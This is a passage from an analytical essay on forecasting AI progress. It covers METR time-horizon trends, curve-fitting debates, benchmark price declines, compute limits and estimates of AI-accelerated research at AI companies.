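| Best MATH score, June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
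| The same, revised | March 2026 | over 100 hours | about 40 hours by November |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that extrapolating the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth looked faster. Its 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Within weeks, Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative.

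So far, though, the January forecast has done better than the revised one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 40-hour week equals the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and is less than half of the revised guess. The figure is approximate, since Faisal takes it from another news outlet, and METR has changed its tasks since January. Still, the revision relied heavily on one estimate for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

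### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predict later results, because many curves that fit past data well predict poorly. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the curve's error on the next six months of results, then added one more result and repeated the process.

In the test, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. One curve was a straight line, one allowed a single change of slope, and five could bend upwards by different amounts. The eighth used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

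Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. More frequent releases can make progress look faster, but the result held when Epoch AI corrected for this by filling in the days between releases. Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate, because several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines.

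WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers during training. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend.

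The finding is more useful for describing the past than for predicting the next change. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because there were no reasoning models yet. The test also had no S-shaped curve among its eight, so it left out the main alternative to continued rapid growth, which is that growth levels off.

### The S-curve hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that alternative. An S-curve rises ever faster at first, passes an inflection point, and then levels off. They fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025:

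*h* = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability scale described earlier, and γ is the level at which the curve flattens. In the best fit, the inflection point is 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to slow.

The S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the S-curve, which has three adjustable parameters rather than two. METR also fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, whereas the error is calculated from differences in the time horizon itself, which are largest for the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

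Later measurements contradict this curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve should level off at no more than about four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours when the paper appeared. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above that limit, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is about nine times the limit.

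Ge and colleagues fitted a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. The basic-ability curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The few months of results since June 2026 are too few to reject this model. They don't yet support it either, since Faisal reports that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026.

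The second model explains why a long exponential trend could end. When several technologies multiply each other's effects, each can level off while the total keeps growing, as long as a new one arrives in time. On this view, continued exponential growth depends on further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning training. Ge and colleagues present their curves as a warning that forecasts are fragile, but they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

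METR gives the main reason not to fit an S-curve before growth has visibly slowed, which is that the early part of the curve looks like an exponential. Small changes in the data can therefore produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, a good exponential fit so far does not rule out a ceiling.

### What a time horizon measures

To time a task, METR usually pays several professionals to attempt it and averages their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve that METR fits for each model as:

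ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%, and it equals 2 raised to the power α / β. If β is 0.5, the model has a 27% chance of success on a task four times as long as its time horizon, and an 80% chance on one about a seventh as long.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model completes half of every kind of two-hour job. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who may need much longer than someone who already knows the code.

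The estimated pace depends on the period and the set of tasks:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10× |
| since 2024, larger set of tasks | 89 days | 17× |
| reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

METR based its second and third estimates on largely the same period, so much of the difference between them comes from the choice of tasks. Starting from 40 hours, a doubling time of seven months gives about three work weeks after a year, and a doubling time of 89 days gives 17 work weeks.

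### Why it is getting harder to measure

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that this progress is becoming harder to track. One problem is the saturation described earlier. By Cotra's count, METR's previous set included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

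Long tasks are also harder to time because people often fail them or are too expensive to hire for long enough. METR therefore relies more often on an expert's guess of how long they take. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with guessed times at 29%.

These problems affect the level of the time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because METR would then underestimate how long those tasks take a typical professional.

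The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend.

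Most year-long projects consist of many smaller jobs that a team could do in parallel. Cotra points out that an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour jobs might make steady progress on a project of any size by dividing it up. Its time horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. For very long tasks, the time a large team needs might be a better measure of difficulty, because adding separate jobs does not increase it.

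The November update also includes work that needs judgement, which is harder to score. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

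### Extrapolating a price

Price forecasts depend heavily on how old the score is, because the decline that Emberson and Roodman measured slows from 75× to 4.7× per year over a score's first two years. If the rate slides steadily between the two on a logarithmic scale, the total fall over the two years is:

exp(2 × (ln 75 + ln 4.7) / 2) = 75 × 4.7 ≈ 350

If the first rate of 75× per year held for two years, the cost would fall by a factor of 75², or about 5,600. At the average rate of 13×, it would fall by a factor of 13², or 169. The table applies these rates to a task that costs $100 when a model first completes it. The first row assumes that the rate stays at 4.7× in the third year.

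| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides from 75× to 4.7× | $2.67 | $0.28 | $0.06 |
| Stays at 75× | $1.33 | $0.02 | $0.0002 |
| Stays at 13× | $7.69 | $0.59 | $0.05 |
| Stays at 4.7× | $21.28 | $4.53 | $0.96 |

After three years, the steady 13× rate gives a price close to that of the sliding rate, because it is too slow at first and too fast later. Assuming that the price will keep falling as fast as it did in the first few months is the serious mistake, and gives a price 16 times too low after two years. The last row is the best guide for a score that is already two years old.

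### What could slow the trend

If a model needs some minimum size to do a task well, its price can fall only so far. Suppose that size is 3 billion active weights, and each weight takes about two operations per token. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost at least 1.25 cents. GPT-5.6 Luna's output costs $1.20 per million tokens, or 96 times as much. If prices kept falling 13× per year, they would reach this floor in under two years. No server uses its chips perfectly, so the real floor is higher and prices would reach it sooner. Further savings would have to come from shorter answers or cheaper chips, and chips improve by only about 1.5× per year.

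Slower growth in compute could also hold back the best models. In a study of time horizons, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that better methods come from experiments, which need compute. Under that assumption, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would take twice as long to double. The researchers project delays of years in some cases. But time horizons have grown faster since 2024 without a matching rise in the growth of training compute, so the link is looser than their model implies.

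Part of that speed-up may be temporary. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can expand it tenfold by increasing the total budget by 9%. If it takes half, the same expansion multiplies the total budget by 5.5. Once developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning, they can expand it only about as fast as their total computing.

Slower compute growth would weaken the trend more if better methods mostly help large training runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.39. When compute grows 5× per year, the measured advantage grows about 1.9× per year without any new invention, but it stops growing if compute does.

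Patel and Han's experiments support the more optimistic view, because newer training data saved more compute than newer model designs even in small runs. Such savings could continue on a fixed budget. They would also spread more easily, which could affect how long governments can restrain advanced AI, a question *The Closing Window* addresses. A limit on the size of training runs would hold back other developers for longer if the best methods help only at large scale.

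### What automated research could add

AI could speed up the trend by doing more of the research behind it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
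|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. They are also expensive, with some researchers using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In a report under the same title in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It cautioned that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably be slower than growth in measures such as the amount of code written.

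The strongest claim of faster overall progress concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusually deep access to the company, found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3× to 3×. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

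Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. If each contributes half and only the methods speed up, they must advance three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range is two to three times.
2. Better methods need both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up methods by a given factor takes the square of that factor in extra work, or four to nine times as much.
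3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra notes that this is close to the roughly twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report. This acceleration, if it were naively extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

The second step depends on whether the benefits of new methods appear only in large experiments. If they do, computing matters more and researchers' work less. If work gets a quarter of the weight instead of half, and the third step is ignored, a twelvefold gain in work speeds up the development of methods by 12^(1/4), or 1.9×, and overall progress by 1.4×. With equal weights, the same gain speeds up the development of methods by 3.5× and overall progress by 2.2×. Both results lie within the range of 1.3× to 3×, so the available measurements can't show which weighting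 is right. If the lower weight for work is right, extra AI labour would soon be limited by a shortage of computing, and progress would be much less likely to keep accelerating.

### How benchmarks compare with work inside the companies

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam compared an extrapolation of METR's chart with the length of task at which agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts.

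OpenAI's two task bands allow a rough check. If I treat them as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and use METR's formula, the results are:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's trend. It is about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour work week. The figures for 80% success hardly changed, which supports Naam, but they are less certain because both bands consist of much longer tasks.

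Some of the gap in level may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Internal tasks can be vague or even impossible, a criticism Naam discusses. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. Either would lower the measured success rate. But people who use AI at work also deal with vague requests, so the lower figures are closer to what they can expect.

### Three extrapolations, from safest to riskiest

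The safest assumption is that scores AI has already reached will get cheaper to achieve. Better chips and competition between sellers would lower prices even if methods stopped improving. The decline is also hard to reverse, because anyone can keep running an open-weight model that reaches the score. How fast prices will fall is less certain, and forecasts for more than about two years ahead have to allow for a possible price floor.

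It is reasonable to expect AI to reach human level quickly on new benchmarks that a program can score. On the seven benchmarks since 2016 described earlier, AI took between 9 and 39 months. If the next one is no different in kind, there is about a one in eight chance that it will take longer than 39 months. The true chance is higher, because those seven exclude benchmarks that AI has not yet beaten. A benchmark designed around judgement, or one that gives models few attempts and no tools, could take much longer.

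The riskiest extrapolation is from benchmarks to all human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

A shorter time horizon need not mean a long delay if it grows equally fast. If the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete doubled every five months, it would rise from 2.2 hours to a 40-hour week in about 21 months, by mid-2028. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, although it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But both calculations are for tasks with a clear result and a success rate of only 50%. There is no established growth rate to extrapolate for work that depends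 on judgement or needs a success rate above 80%.
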